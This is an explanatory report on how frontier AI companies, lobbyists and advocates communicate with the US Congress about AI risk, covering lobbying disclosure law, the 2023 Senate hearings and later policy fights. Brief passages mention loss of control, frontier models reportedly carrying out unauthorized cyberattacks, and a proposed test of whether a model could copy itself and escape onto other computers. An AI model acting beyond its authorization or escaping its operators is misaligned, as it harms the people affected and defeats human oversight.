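# How the US Congress and the AI industry communicate about the risks of frontier AI

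## Who speaks to Congress about AI risk, and under what rules

The US Congress has been hearing warnings about advanced artificial intelligence since 2023, many of them from the companies that build it. These companies testify at hearings, meet members in private, brief staff, hire lobbyists and go on podcasts. Chipmakers, investors, researchers and campaign groups also seek lawmakers' attention. A 1995 law requires public disclosure of some of this contact but does not cover much of it.

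Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that train them are called frontier developers. Because the most capable models keep changing, laws need a fixed test for which models they cover. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

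### What lawmakers hear about

"AI risk" covers several different kinds of harm. The governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of expert reports on them. More than 100 specialists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it can go wrong. It groups the risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*). Malfunctions include both unreliable output and loss of control. A legislator has reason to treat those two separately, which makes four kinds of risk.

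Misuse is harm that a person does with AI, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's network. An accident is a failure nobody wanted, such as a chatbot giving misleading information to someone who relies on it. Social harms come from wide use of systems that may be working as designed, and job loss is the usual example. The *International AI safety report 2026*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives similar examples.

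Loss of human control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it. This has already happened on a limited scale. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models carrying out cyberattacks that nobody had authorized. The gravest warnings concern superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task. If people lost control of such a system, they might be unable to regain it.

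### Who handles AI in Congress

No single committee is in charge of AI. Every member has a personal office, whose staff cover whatever the member must vote on, from farm policy to semiconductors. Committee staff specialize by subject. They prepare hearings and work on bills for the committee's chair or its senior minority member. Party leaders have most of the say over which bills get a vote of the whole chamber.

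Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, ran into the problem of committee jurisdiction in June 2026 with their 269-page discussion draft, the text of a possible bill released for comment before it is introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees because it covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, job training and model safety. The sponsors split it up, and eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee, which oversees federal research, in July. The safety rules for the largest models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to Energy and Commerce, the committee that writes consumer protection law. By mid-September, none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

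More committees are involved when the subject is chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee follows export licenses, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on December 3, 2026, about whether powerful chips could have reached China. Because authority is spread across so many committees, whoever arranges a briefing also decides which members can ask questions. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* that House Republicans had left the Intelligence Committee out of a briefing by Huang. Democratic sources told them that their party had no part in the decision.

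Some members want a single body to handle AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat set to become Speaker in January 2027, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders were working against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus cannot pass bills, but its members plan to help write some and to look into cases where an AI system fails or is compromised.

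The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, so every committee will have a Democratic chair. This matters to companies because chairs can compel them to answer questions. According to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), the chair of the House oversight committee has typically been able to follow a voluntary letter with a subpoena after little more than consulting the other party's senior member.

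### Who addresses them

The most prominent frontier developers in Washington are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They don't form a bloc. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic often disagree about what regulation is necessary, although leaders of both have supported letting independent watchdogs assess how they develop their models. Google and Meta, like Microsoft, are also large technology firms with older business before Congress, such as privacy and antitrust.

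Nvidia's main interest is selling chips, including to China. Investors also speak to Congress, most visibly the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. So do trade associations such as the Business Software Alliance, which companies in an industry fund to lobby on their behalf.

Safety advocates are non-profit groups and researchers who ask for rules on severe risks. For example, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer. Labor unions such as the AFL-CIO speak for workers whose jobs AI may change, and consumer groups such as Public Citizen speak for people who use AI products. Several other organizations don't fit neatly into these groups. Lau and colleagues mention the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders that wants the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky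 models. A fellow at the Institute for Family Studies, which works on marriage and child welfare, accuses Congress of inaction under the influence of technology lobbyists.

### What the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies equally to all of them. It requires some paid advocates to report that they lobbied Congress, but it doesn't restrict what anyone may say to Congress.

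The rules depend on what counts as a "lobbying contact". *Title 2—The Congress* of the U.S. Code defines this as an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about legislation, regulation, a federal program or a nomination that needs Senate approval. Covered officials in Congress include the members and the staff of personal offices, committees, party leaders and caucuses, so a call to a junior aide can count just as a meeting with a senator can.

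A lobbyist is someone who is paid for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. Time spent on preparation and background research for contacts counts toward the 20 percent. Both conditions must hold for the same person. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) describes a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 percent but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

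Registration also depends on quarterly dollar thresholds, which are adjusted for inflation and last changed in January 2025. An organization with its own lobbyists must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that brings in more than $3,500. Registration is due within 45 days of the lobbyist making a second contact or being hired to make more than one, whichever comes first. Someone who speaks to Congress unpaid, as an academic might, does not have to register.

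Once registered, the organization or firm files a report called an LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter. It contains:

- the income or spending on lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000;
- codes for the general subject areas, and a description of the specific issues, with bill numbers where there are any;
- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted;
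- the names of the lobbyists and, for new ones, any covered government post they held in the previous 20 years;
- any foreign entity's interest in the issues.

Registrants and individual lobbyists also report their political contributions twice a year, on a separate form.

The LD-2 lobbying report names the chamber contacted, but not the senator, the aide, the date or the side the lobbyist took. *Feeling the Elephant*, by a writer at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (cainhillier), examines a filing for the last quarter of 2024, in which Microsoft paid the lobbying firm West Front Strategies $60,000. One entry lists artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply chain security, online liability, privacy and government surveillance together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the quarter's lobbying concerned AI. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, the public should be able to learn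 the client's specific issues from the entry alone, and this one falls well short.

Lobbying spending is also hard to add up accurately. A company with its own lobbyists must include in its total what it pays outside firms and the share of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. The outside firms report the same fees, so a sum of all the filings counts those fees twice. Companies may also choose between the Act's definition of lobbying and the tax code's, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public, so two companies doing the same work can report different amounts.

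The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, checks a sample of lobbying filings each year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined 101 quarterly reports and estimated that filers could document their income or expenses in 94 percent of cases, but that 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job. These estimates cover only people who file, because GAO does not look for people who should have registered but never did. It also does not test whether a report shows all the lobbying that took place. Violations can bring civil penalties of up to $200,000 each and criminal sentences of up to five years in prison.

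### What stays out of the reports

The Act's long list of exceptions to what counts as a lobbying contact includes speeches, articles and anything else made available to the public, as well as statements through a "medium of mass communication". The statute doesn't mention podcasts, but they plainly fit. If a chief executive spends two hours on a popular show describing the dangers of AI and the law that Congress ought to pass, no LD-2 has to list it as a contact, even if senators listen.

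Testimony to a committee is exempt, and so is anything a subpoena compels. These exemptions matter little when the hearing is public, but the exemption for written information that an official has requested matters more. If a committee aide emails a developer to ask how a safety test works, the written answer does not count as a lobbying contact, and usually no one else will see it. Communications that nobody could report without unlawfully disclosing information are also exempt, which would include classified briefings.

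Most executives fall below the time threshold, since few chief executives spend 20 percent of a quarter, or about 13 working days, on lobbying. U.S. House of Representatives guidance gives the example of a defense contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to meet an official about a contract. The contractor must include the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary in its lobbying total. It does not list the executive as a lobbyist, and the subject areas on the form cover only what listed lobbyists did. The most consequential meeting of the quarter may therefore appear only as a few thousand dollars within a rounded sum, and the meeting does not appear at all if the company employs no lobbyist.

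In another example from the guidance, a corporation plans an advertising campaign urging citizens to write to their representatives. The cost of the strategic plan counts as lobbying, but the fees for placing the advertisements count only if the corporation has chosen the tax code's definition. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, report under election law instead.

The Senate has passed two amendments to the Act, both concerning foreign ties, according to Inside Political Law's *Senate Advances Bills to Broaden Foreign Agent Disclosures in Lobbying Reports* (2026). The *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (2026) would go further and expand the range of people and activities that the law covers. Four House members introduced it in January 2026, and it went to the Judiciary Committee.

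### Subsidy and capture

Disclosure shows, at best, that contact took place. It is harder to tell whether the contact changed anything, but two ideas from political science help.

Lobbyists spend much of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which older accounts of lobbying as persuasion or as a trade of money for votes do not explain well. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, explains this by members' limited time. Members care about more issues than their offices have time to work on. When a lobbyist provides facts, analysis or draft text on one of those issues, the work takes less time, so the member does more of it. This free help is called an information subsidy. It can work without changing the member's opinions, so one would have to look for its effect in which bills members write and how hard they push them, rather than in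 changed votes. AI is a technical subject in which few congressional staff have deep training, so this help is very useful to them, and some of it goes unreported because of the exemption for written answers.

Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the regulated companies instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), concluding that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In his account, a few firms with a great deal at stake will organize, while millions of voters who each have little at stake will not. He also expected established firms to favor rules that keep newcomers out. In the narrow sense, capture happens inside a regulatory agency. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, *Regulatory Capture*,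 allows a broader sense that covers any state intervention. The broader sense applies to AI statutes that Congress has yet to pass.

Dickinson concludes that legislatures should pass fewer laws aimed at particular technologies because the largest firms will shape whatever passes. Someone who wants strict rules could agree that firms have this influence but conclude that companies should be kept away from the drafting.

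Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois, and the reporter Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that a federal bill modeled on those laws would meet less industry resistance for that reason. The companies' involvement could mean that they wrote their own rules, or that their understanding of the technology helped make the laws work. Such help does not prove that an industry has captured lawmakers, and the content of the rules is better evidence than who took part. For example, California's publishing requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which suggests that the law was not meant to shut out small competitors.

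### Channels and their records

There are good records of what companies say in public hearings and on podcasts, but poor records of most of their other communication with Congress.

| Channel | Who hears it | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony at an open hearing | Committee members, staff, press and public | Yes: video, transcript and written statement |
| Meeting with a registered lobbyist | One member or a few staff | Partial: LD-2 gives issues and chamber, not the people met |
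| Meeting with an executive who is not a lobbyist | Usually members or party leaders | Little: a share of the cost in the LD-2 total, if the company is registered |
| Closed briefing | Invited members or staff | Usually none of the content |
| Written answer to an office's request | The office that asked | None, unless someone publishes it |
| Comments on a discussion draft | The sponsors and their staff | Varies: some groups publish theirs, and lobbyists' work on the draft belongs in the LD-2 |
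| Podcast, speech or article | Anyone, lawmakers included | Yes: the recording or text, but no lobbying report |
| Issue advertising | Voters, and through them members | The advertisement itself; often no lobbying report of the media fees |
| Super PAC spending | Voters and candidates | Yes: filings with the Federal Election Commission |

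## 2023: company leaders ask Congress for regulation

In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington and asked Congress to regulate his industry. The night before his Senate testimony, he had a private dinner with dozens of House members, several of whom told CNBC that his remarks had impressed them, according to Fortune (2023). At the hearing the next morning, Altman and two other witnesses answered questions under oath for nearly three hours. There is a transcript of the hearing but not of the dinner.

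### Altman before the Senate

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy and technology, opened the hearing with a recorded statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. Thirteen senators attended. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has long criticized current AI methods.

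The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes an exchange that shows how easily a warning about human extinction could turn into a conversation about jobs. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

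Altman said he expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and he described GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, as a tool that was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear, and said it probably wasn't employment. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He said this could happen in many ways, but he didn't describe one.

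Altman was more specific when senators asked about rules. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to name, in plain English, two or three regulations they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. He would also require models to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and have independent auditors check the results.

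Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman where the threshold for regulation should be. Altman thought one based on the computing power used in training would be the easiest to write, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. He wanted lighter rules for smaller companies, open-source developers and academic researchers.

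The licensing proposal would have had little effect on OpenAI at first. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the license was meant for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for what models could do in 2023. He also rejected the six-month pause in training that Marcus and thousands of others had called for in an open letter that spring. He said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but he wanted the decision to stop training to depend on safety standards rather than a fixed schedule. When he returned to the Senate in 2025, he was much less supportive of requiring government approval.

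Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them." But the companies didn't agree on what they were asking for. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, but not the underlying technology. She told Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that she didn't think a new agency was necessary, and he was incredulous. Later, under gentler questioning from Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, she agreed she could imagine the need for one.

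Some of the doubts about an agency came from senators. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the panel's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they are supposed to watch. Blumenthal warned that without scientific expertise, a new agency would be outmatched by the companies' scientists. Marcus named regulatory capture as a danger, and Altman had just cautioned against rules that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. Critics soon accused the large companies of wanting such rules.

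Hawley's alternative was to let people sue AI companies. He and Blumenthal soon introduced a bill to deny the companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Blumenthal said at the July hearing that they had based the bill on what witnesses had told them. His statement is unusually direct evidence that testimony led to legislation, but it isn't evidence that the witnesses persuaded him, because he had told the May hearing that he already favored abolishing Section 230 some 15 years earlier. The witnesses helped him do something he already wanted to do, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy would predict.

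Altman also offered help that might not appear in any public record. He promised Kennedy a longer list of dangerous capabilities to test for and the names of people qualified to run the new agency. He offered Ossoff's office a more careful definition of the models that should need a license. The committee printed Altman's written answers to four senators' formal questions, but the list that Kennedy asked for would have come under the lobbying law's exemption for requested information.

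### The friendly tone

The senators were warmer toward Altman than committees had been toward the heads of Facebook and Google. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, told a reporter that this showed how well intimate events such as the dinner had worked. She also said that executives like the former Google chief Eric Schmidt were encouraging the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand. She objected to this idea, which in her view shifts accountability from elected officials to the industry that benefits.

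Altman had also met privately with senators before the hearing. Those meetings may explain its tone better than the dinner does, since the dinner guests were House members and the questioners at the hearing were senators. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery at the hearing for meeting with senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do." Booker said that their earlier conversations had made him believe in Altman's values. Even Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, vouched for his sincerity and said it was more apparent in person than it could be on television.

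Another, simpler explanation for the senators' lack of hostility is that Altman agreed with most of what they proposed. Their questions became sharper where constituents had money at stake. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked him to commit to not training models on songwriters' copyrighted work without their consent. Altman said that creators deserved control and should benefit, but he did not make the commitment. When Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, pressed him about payment for local newspapers, he offered little more than goodwill.

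Senators and witnesses barely discussed superintelligence. Near the end, Hawley listed the harms he had noted: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. Marcus had already said that they had hardly discussed long-term risk. Altman thought the focus on current risks had been appropriate, but he asked senators to also spend time on more capable systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away.

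### Amodei puts dates on the danger

Ten weeks later, the same panel heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had earlier worked at OpenAI. Two prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also testified. Only five senators are on record as present. The witnesses gave a much more detailed warning than Altman had.

In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them:

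- **Already present or imminent:** bias, factual errors, misinformation, and threats to privacy and copyright.
- **In two to three years:** misuse of AI for large-scale destruction, above all with biological weapons, but possibly also in cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology.
- **Later:** loss of control over systems that act on their own, with a threat to humanity as a whole at the extreme.

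He asked senators to focus on the middle group because those dangers were both severe and close. The long-term dangers, he wrote, might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real." He thought lawmakers could best address them by first dealing with nearer problems, which would serve as practice.

Amodei based his warning about biological weapons on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity specialists. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expert knowledge that can't be found through Google or in textbooks, and the study examined whether AI models could supply it. Amodei reported that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He said that if progress continued and nobody added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them sometime between mid-2025 and mid-2026, making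 many more people capable of a large attack.

Amodei extrapolated his dates from three growth rates, which he gave the senators. The number of chips used to train a leading model was growing two- to fivefold each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling roughly every year. Multiplied together, those rates imply growth of about six to twenty times a year. But the forecast also depended on how much growth it would take to get from an unreliable answer about pathogens to a reliable one, which the rates do not show. Amodei described the biology study only in broad outline, for obvious reasons, and offered any interested senator a private briefing. The most important evidence was therefore available only from the company, in private.

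Amodei's requests partly overlapped with Altman's. He wanted Congress to protect the supply chain for advanced AI, from chipmaking equipment to finished models, which thieves might copy from companies' servers. He also wanted it to require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, and to fund the science of testing AI, which he considered far behind the science of testing cars or airplanes. He suggested that NIST, the existing federal agency for measurement and standards, oversee the process, whereas Altman had called for a new body. Amodei also acknowledged, as Altman had not at the May hearing, that rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary.

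Amodei himself raised the obvious question of why Anthropic was building the technology at all. He answered that the benefits could be enormous, that giving up AI in the United States would hand it to adversaries, and that the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI. All three answers are also reasons for Anthropic to stay in business, so senators could not treat them as disinterested, though that doesn't make them wrong.

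Senators of both parties reacted with alarm, Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The transcript of this second hearing, also in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* series (2024), shows that Blumenthal had changed his emphasis since May. He now spoke of AI that could, on its own, create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. He had also concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, and he wanted it to research countermeasures as well as write rules.

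Blumenthal, the chairman, gave an earlier and firmer date for superhuman AI than the witnesses' answers supported. He told the three that they all seemed to agree it was "perhaps just a couple of years away." Bengio corrected him, saying it might take a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei's estimate of two to three years applied to biological misuse. He expected truly autonomous models to take longer, though perhaps not a whole lot longer.

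Hawley focused more on who owned AI than on the risk of it going rogue. He asked about press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%, and Amodei confirmed that they sounded broadly correct. Hawley considered it dystopian for two or three corporations to control AI and behave like governments. He also asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. Amodei returned to his timetable in reply, saying that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years and that he expected the first severe dangers sooner than that.

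In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that would have required developers of the most advanced models to obtain a license from an independent oversight body. The proposal was close to what Altman had asked for in May, but Congress did not enact it.

### The AI Insight Forums

Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, had set up a separate process with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Between September and December 2023 they held nine closed meetings for senators, called AI Insight Forums.

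Normally, a committee questions witnesses in public and then writes a bill within its own area. Schumer argued that hearings still mattered but would be too slow on their own for a technology changing so quickly. The forums would give senators from every committee the same background at the same time, and the committees would write the legislation afterwards. Young and the other organizers also defended the forums as a way to educate members before they legislated. One practical argument for this approach was that many committees claim jurisdiction over AI.

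The guest list for the first forum, on September 13, included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt. It also included the heads of the AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild, a national teachers' union and a civil rights coalition. The second forum, in October, was about innovation. Its 21 guests included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, academics and civil rights campaigners. Later sessions covered jobs, high-risk uses, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. One in December was devoted to "doomsday scenarios," including the loss of human control.

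Hawley refused to attend the first forum, objecting that the Senate had invited the largest technology companies to give it advice and then shut the public out. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also objected to the closed doors, and to a format in which senators mostly listened while Schumer ran the discussion. At a hearing, a senator can follow up on an evasive answer, as Graham did with Montgomery. In May, Altman had given a direct answer about his worst fear only after another witness spoke out of turn.

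At the first forum, Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand. Musk said afterwards that there was an overwhelming consensus. But the question was so broad that IBM and OpenAI could both say yes, even though they had disagreed in May about whether there should be an agency. Several participants also warned against moving too fast.

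In May 2024 the four organizers published their conclusions as a roadmap for AI policy in the Senate. Its chapters matched the forum topics almost one for one. Its most concrete item was an endorsement of at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research. Rounds had said after the second forum that AI would need about $56 billion over three years. The $32 billion figure came from an earlier national commission on AI and security chaired by Schmidt, who was later a guest at the forums.

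The four senators were much less specific about safety. They encouraged committees to work out when developers should have to test a model before releasing it, and they backed a federal privacy law without drafting one. They did not propose a licensing agency. Critics complained that after months of private meetings the Senate had a spending target and a list of topics for further study. The senators returned the job of writing any rules to the committees that the forums had bypassed.

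### A study of the hearings

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines whether the industry shaped how senators thought about AI. It covers the two hearings described above and four more that the same subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, on legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. The six hearings had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony.

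Leach first classified each witness by affiliation. She then marked passages of one to six lines in the testimony and grouped them into themes to find shared understandings of AI. This method, called thematic analysis, is good at finding patterns in how people talk. It does not show how frequent those patterns are unless the researcher also counts them, and Leach reports no counts.

She describes the participants as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry. Her text puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen, but her own list has all 21 witnesses, and the result depends on who counts:

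| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed only as current technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also those listed under both industry and research | 11 | 52% |
| Also those listed as formerly in industry | 13 | 62% |

The broadest count includes Marcus, who spent the May hearing criticizing OpenAI, and former insiders who came to the last hearing to warn about their old employers. It would be misleading to treat them as speaking for the industry. The narrowest count groups three small companies from the deepfake hearing with OpenAI and Microsoft. The list does support the complaint that none of the 21 witnesses came from a labor union or a consumer group.

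One of the three recurring ideas Leach found was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. She shows that senators sometimes repeated the companies' hopes without their caveats. For example, Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. Blumenthal's July summary of the dates given for superintelligence fits the same pattern, which suggests that senators could exaggerate the dangers as well as the benefits.

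A second belief was that AI is inevitable. Booker said in May 2023 that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, later used the same image. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies must stay ahead because they build American values into the technology. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried at the May hearing about Chinese systems that reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

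In Leach's main examples, the hearing dates don't support her argument that industry representatives put these ideas forward and senators then took them up. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Leach also places Dally's remark about preserving the American lead at the first hearing, which makes it look as though he spoke before Coons or alongside him. The senators may have picked up such ideas from companies in private or from the news, or they may have held them for years. To find out which, a researcher would need to know what the senators thought before the companies came to see them.

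Some of the testimony also conflicts with her account of inevitability. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. But Altman agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to take away a developer's license, and Blumenthal wanted licensing for high-risk development. Amodei went further, accepting in writing that a slowdown might be necessary. Her point holds better for the proposed pause, which Blumenthal and Booker both said would never happen.

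Leach is open about her standpoint. She draws on scholars who regard much of the talk about AI as hype, and she states as fact that AI models copy rather than learn. Her conclusion that the hearings neglected existing harms is fair for energy use and environmental damage, which barely came up in May, but senators spent much of that hearing on fake election information, copyright and jobs. She worked alone and does not report that a second reader checked her work. Someone who thought AI models do learn might have read the same passages about future cures as reasonable forecasts instead of a narrative that served the industry.

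## Late 2023 to 2025: the dispute over why companies warn of danger

In the second half of 2023, people in the technology industry began telling lawmakers that fears of catastrophe were overblown, that a licensing agency would entrench a few large firms, and that strict rules would help China. The same people also questioned why executives such as Altman and Amodei were warning about their own products, and members of Congress have heard accusations about motive ever since.

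### The counter-lobby

IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and groups funded by the libertarian businessman Charles Koch promoted the new message, though their interests differed. Meta lets anyone download and modify its Llama models, a practice that would become risky for the company if the law held developers responsible for what others did with their models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that might struggle to get a license. IBM had already told senators in May 2023 that it preferred rules on particular uses of AI. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, and the Koch-funded groups oppose regulation in many industries.

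Axios found in federal filings that Andreessen Horowitz registered to lobby for the first time in the third quarter of 2023 and spent $120,000. That quarter, Meta spent $5.1 million and IBM $1.6 million on lobbying on all subjects, while Anthropic spent at least $50,000. The large companies were on different sides. Google and Microsoft, which spent $3 million and $2.3 million, had just joined OpenAI and Anthropic in founding the Frontier Model Forum to talk to governments about AI policy. Meta and IBM belonged to the AI Alliance, which promotes open models.

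Wei, Ezell and colleagues report in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that by early 2024, companies were telling policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "arms race" with China. Companies also argued that open-source models, which outsiders can download and adapt, drove economic growth. Some executives dismissed outside experts as out of date and said that the "builders" who really understood AI weren't afraid of it. That last claim was hard to reconcile with a 2023 statement, signed by both Altman and Amodei, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

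In December 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support like-minded candidates and oppose those it considered hostile to advanced technology. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm's access grew after Donald Trump returned to office. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by February 2026, White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly called the firm before anyone else outside government about moves that could affect companies' AI plans.

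### What Lieu and Obernolte said

Two California representatives with computer science degrees, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte, show how hard it is to trace a lawmaker's views to lobbying.

In *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, published in January 2023, Lieu (2023) called for a federal agency dedicated to AI. He didn't think Congress would create one immediately, so he proposed a commission to design it. Most of his examples were existing harms, such as a multicar crash involving Tesla's driving software and facial recognition that misidentifies people with darker skin, and he did not mention human extinction.

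Obernolte was skeptical of the more dramatic scenarios from the start. In March 2023, he said he often had to tell colleagues that the chief dangers would not come from "evil robots" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Media*). In a May profile in the Press Herald, he compared chatbots to parrots and opposed handing the whole issue to a new agency. He worried about privacy, cybercrime, the manipulation of behavior and large companies hoarding training data. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (2023), he called the real risks "far more abstract, but still equally concerning." He repeated the remark about robots while leading a House task force on AI (Ripon Society, *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

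Obernolte had therefore reached his position months before Andreessen Horowitz registered to lobby. He had also run a video game company for many years, so lobbying is not necessary to explain his sympathy for software developers.

By 2026 both men were sponsoring bills aimed at the most powerful systems, which the counter-lobby had wanted Congress to worry less about. Obernolte, who had said in 2023 that Congress should define the risks before regulating, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Lieu introduced a bill requiring developers to keep the technical ability to throttle or shut down their strongest models. According to his office's *Artificial Intelligence* page, that July he said he was "still freaked out" and that AI had accelerated much faster than he had thought possible.

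### Members of Congress against a California bill

Democrats in Congress also made the counter-lobby's arguments in letters, most visibly during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. It would have required developers to disclose how they prevented large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down, and it would have made them liable for catastrophes.

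Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. She rarely contacted the legislature about state bills, she said, but felt obliged to this time. Her letter, from House Science Committee Democrats (2024), makes four main objections:

- The science of AI safety was "still in its infancy," and the bill relied on federal testing guidance that did not yet exist.
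- The bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job displacement.
- Developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for other people's misuse.
- Companies might leave California or withhold products there, as Meta had recently withheld a model from Europe.

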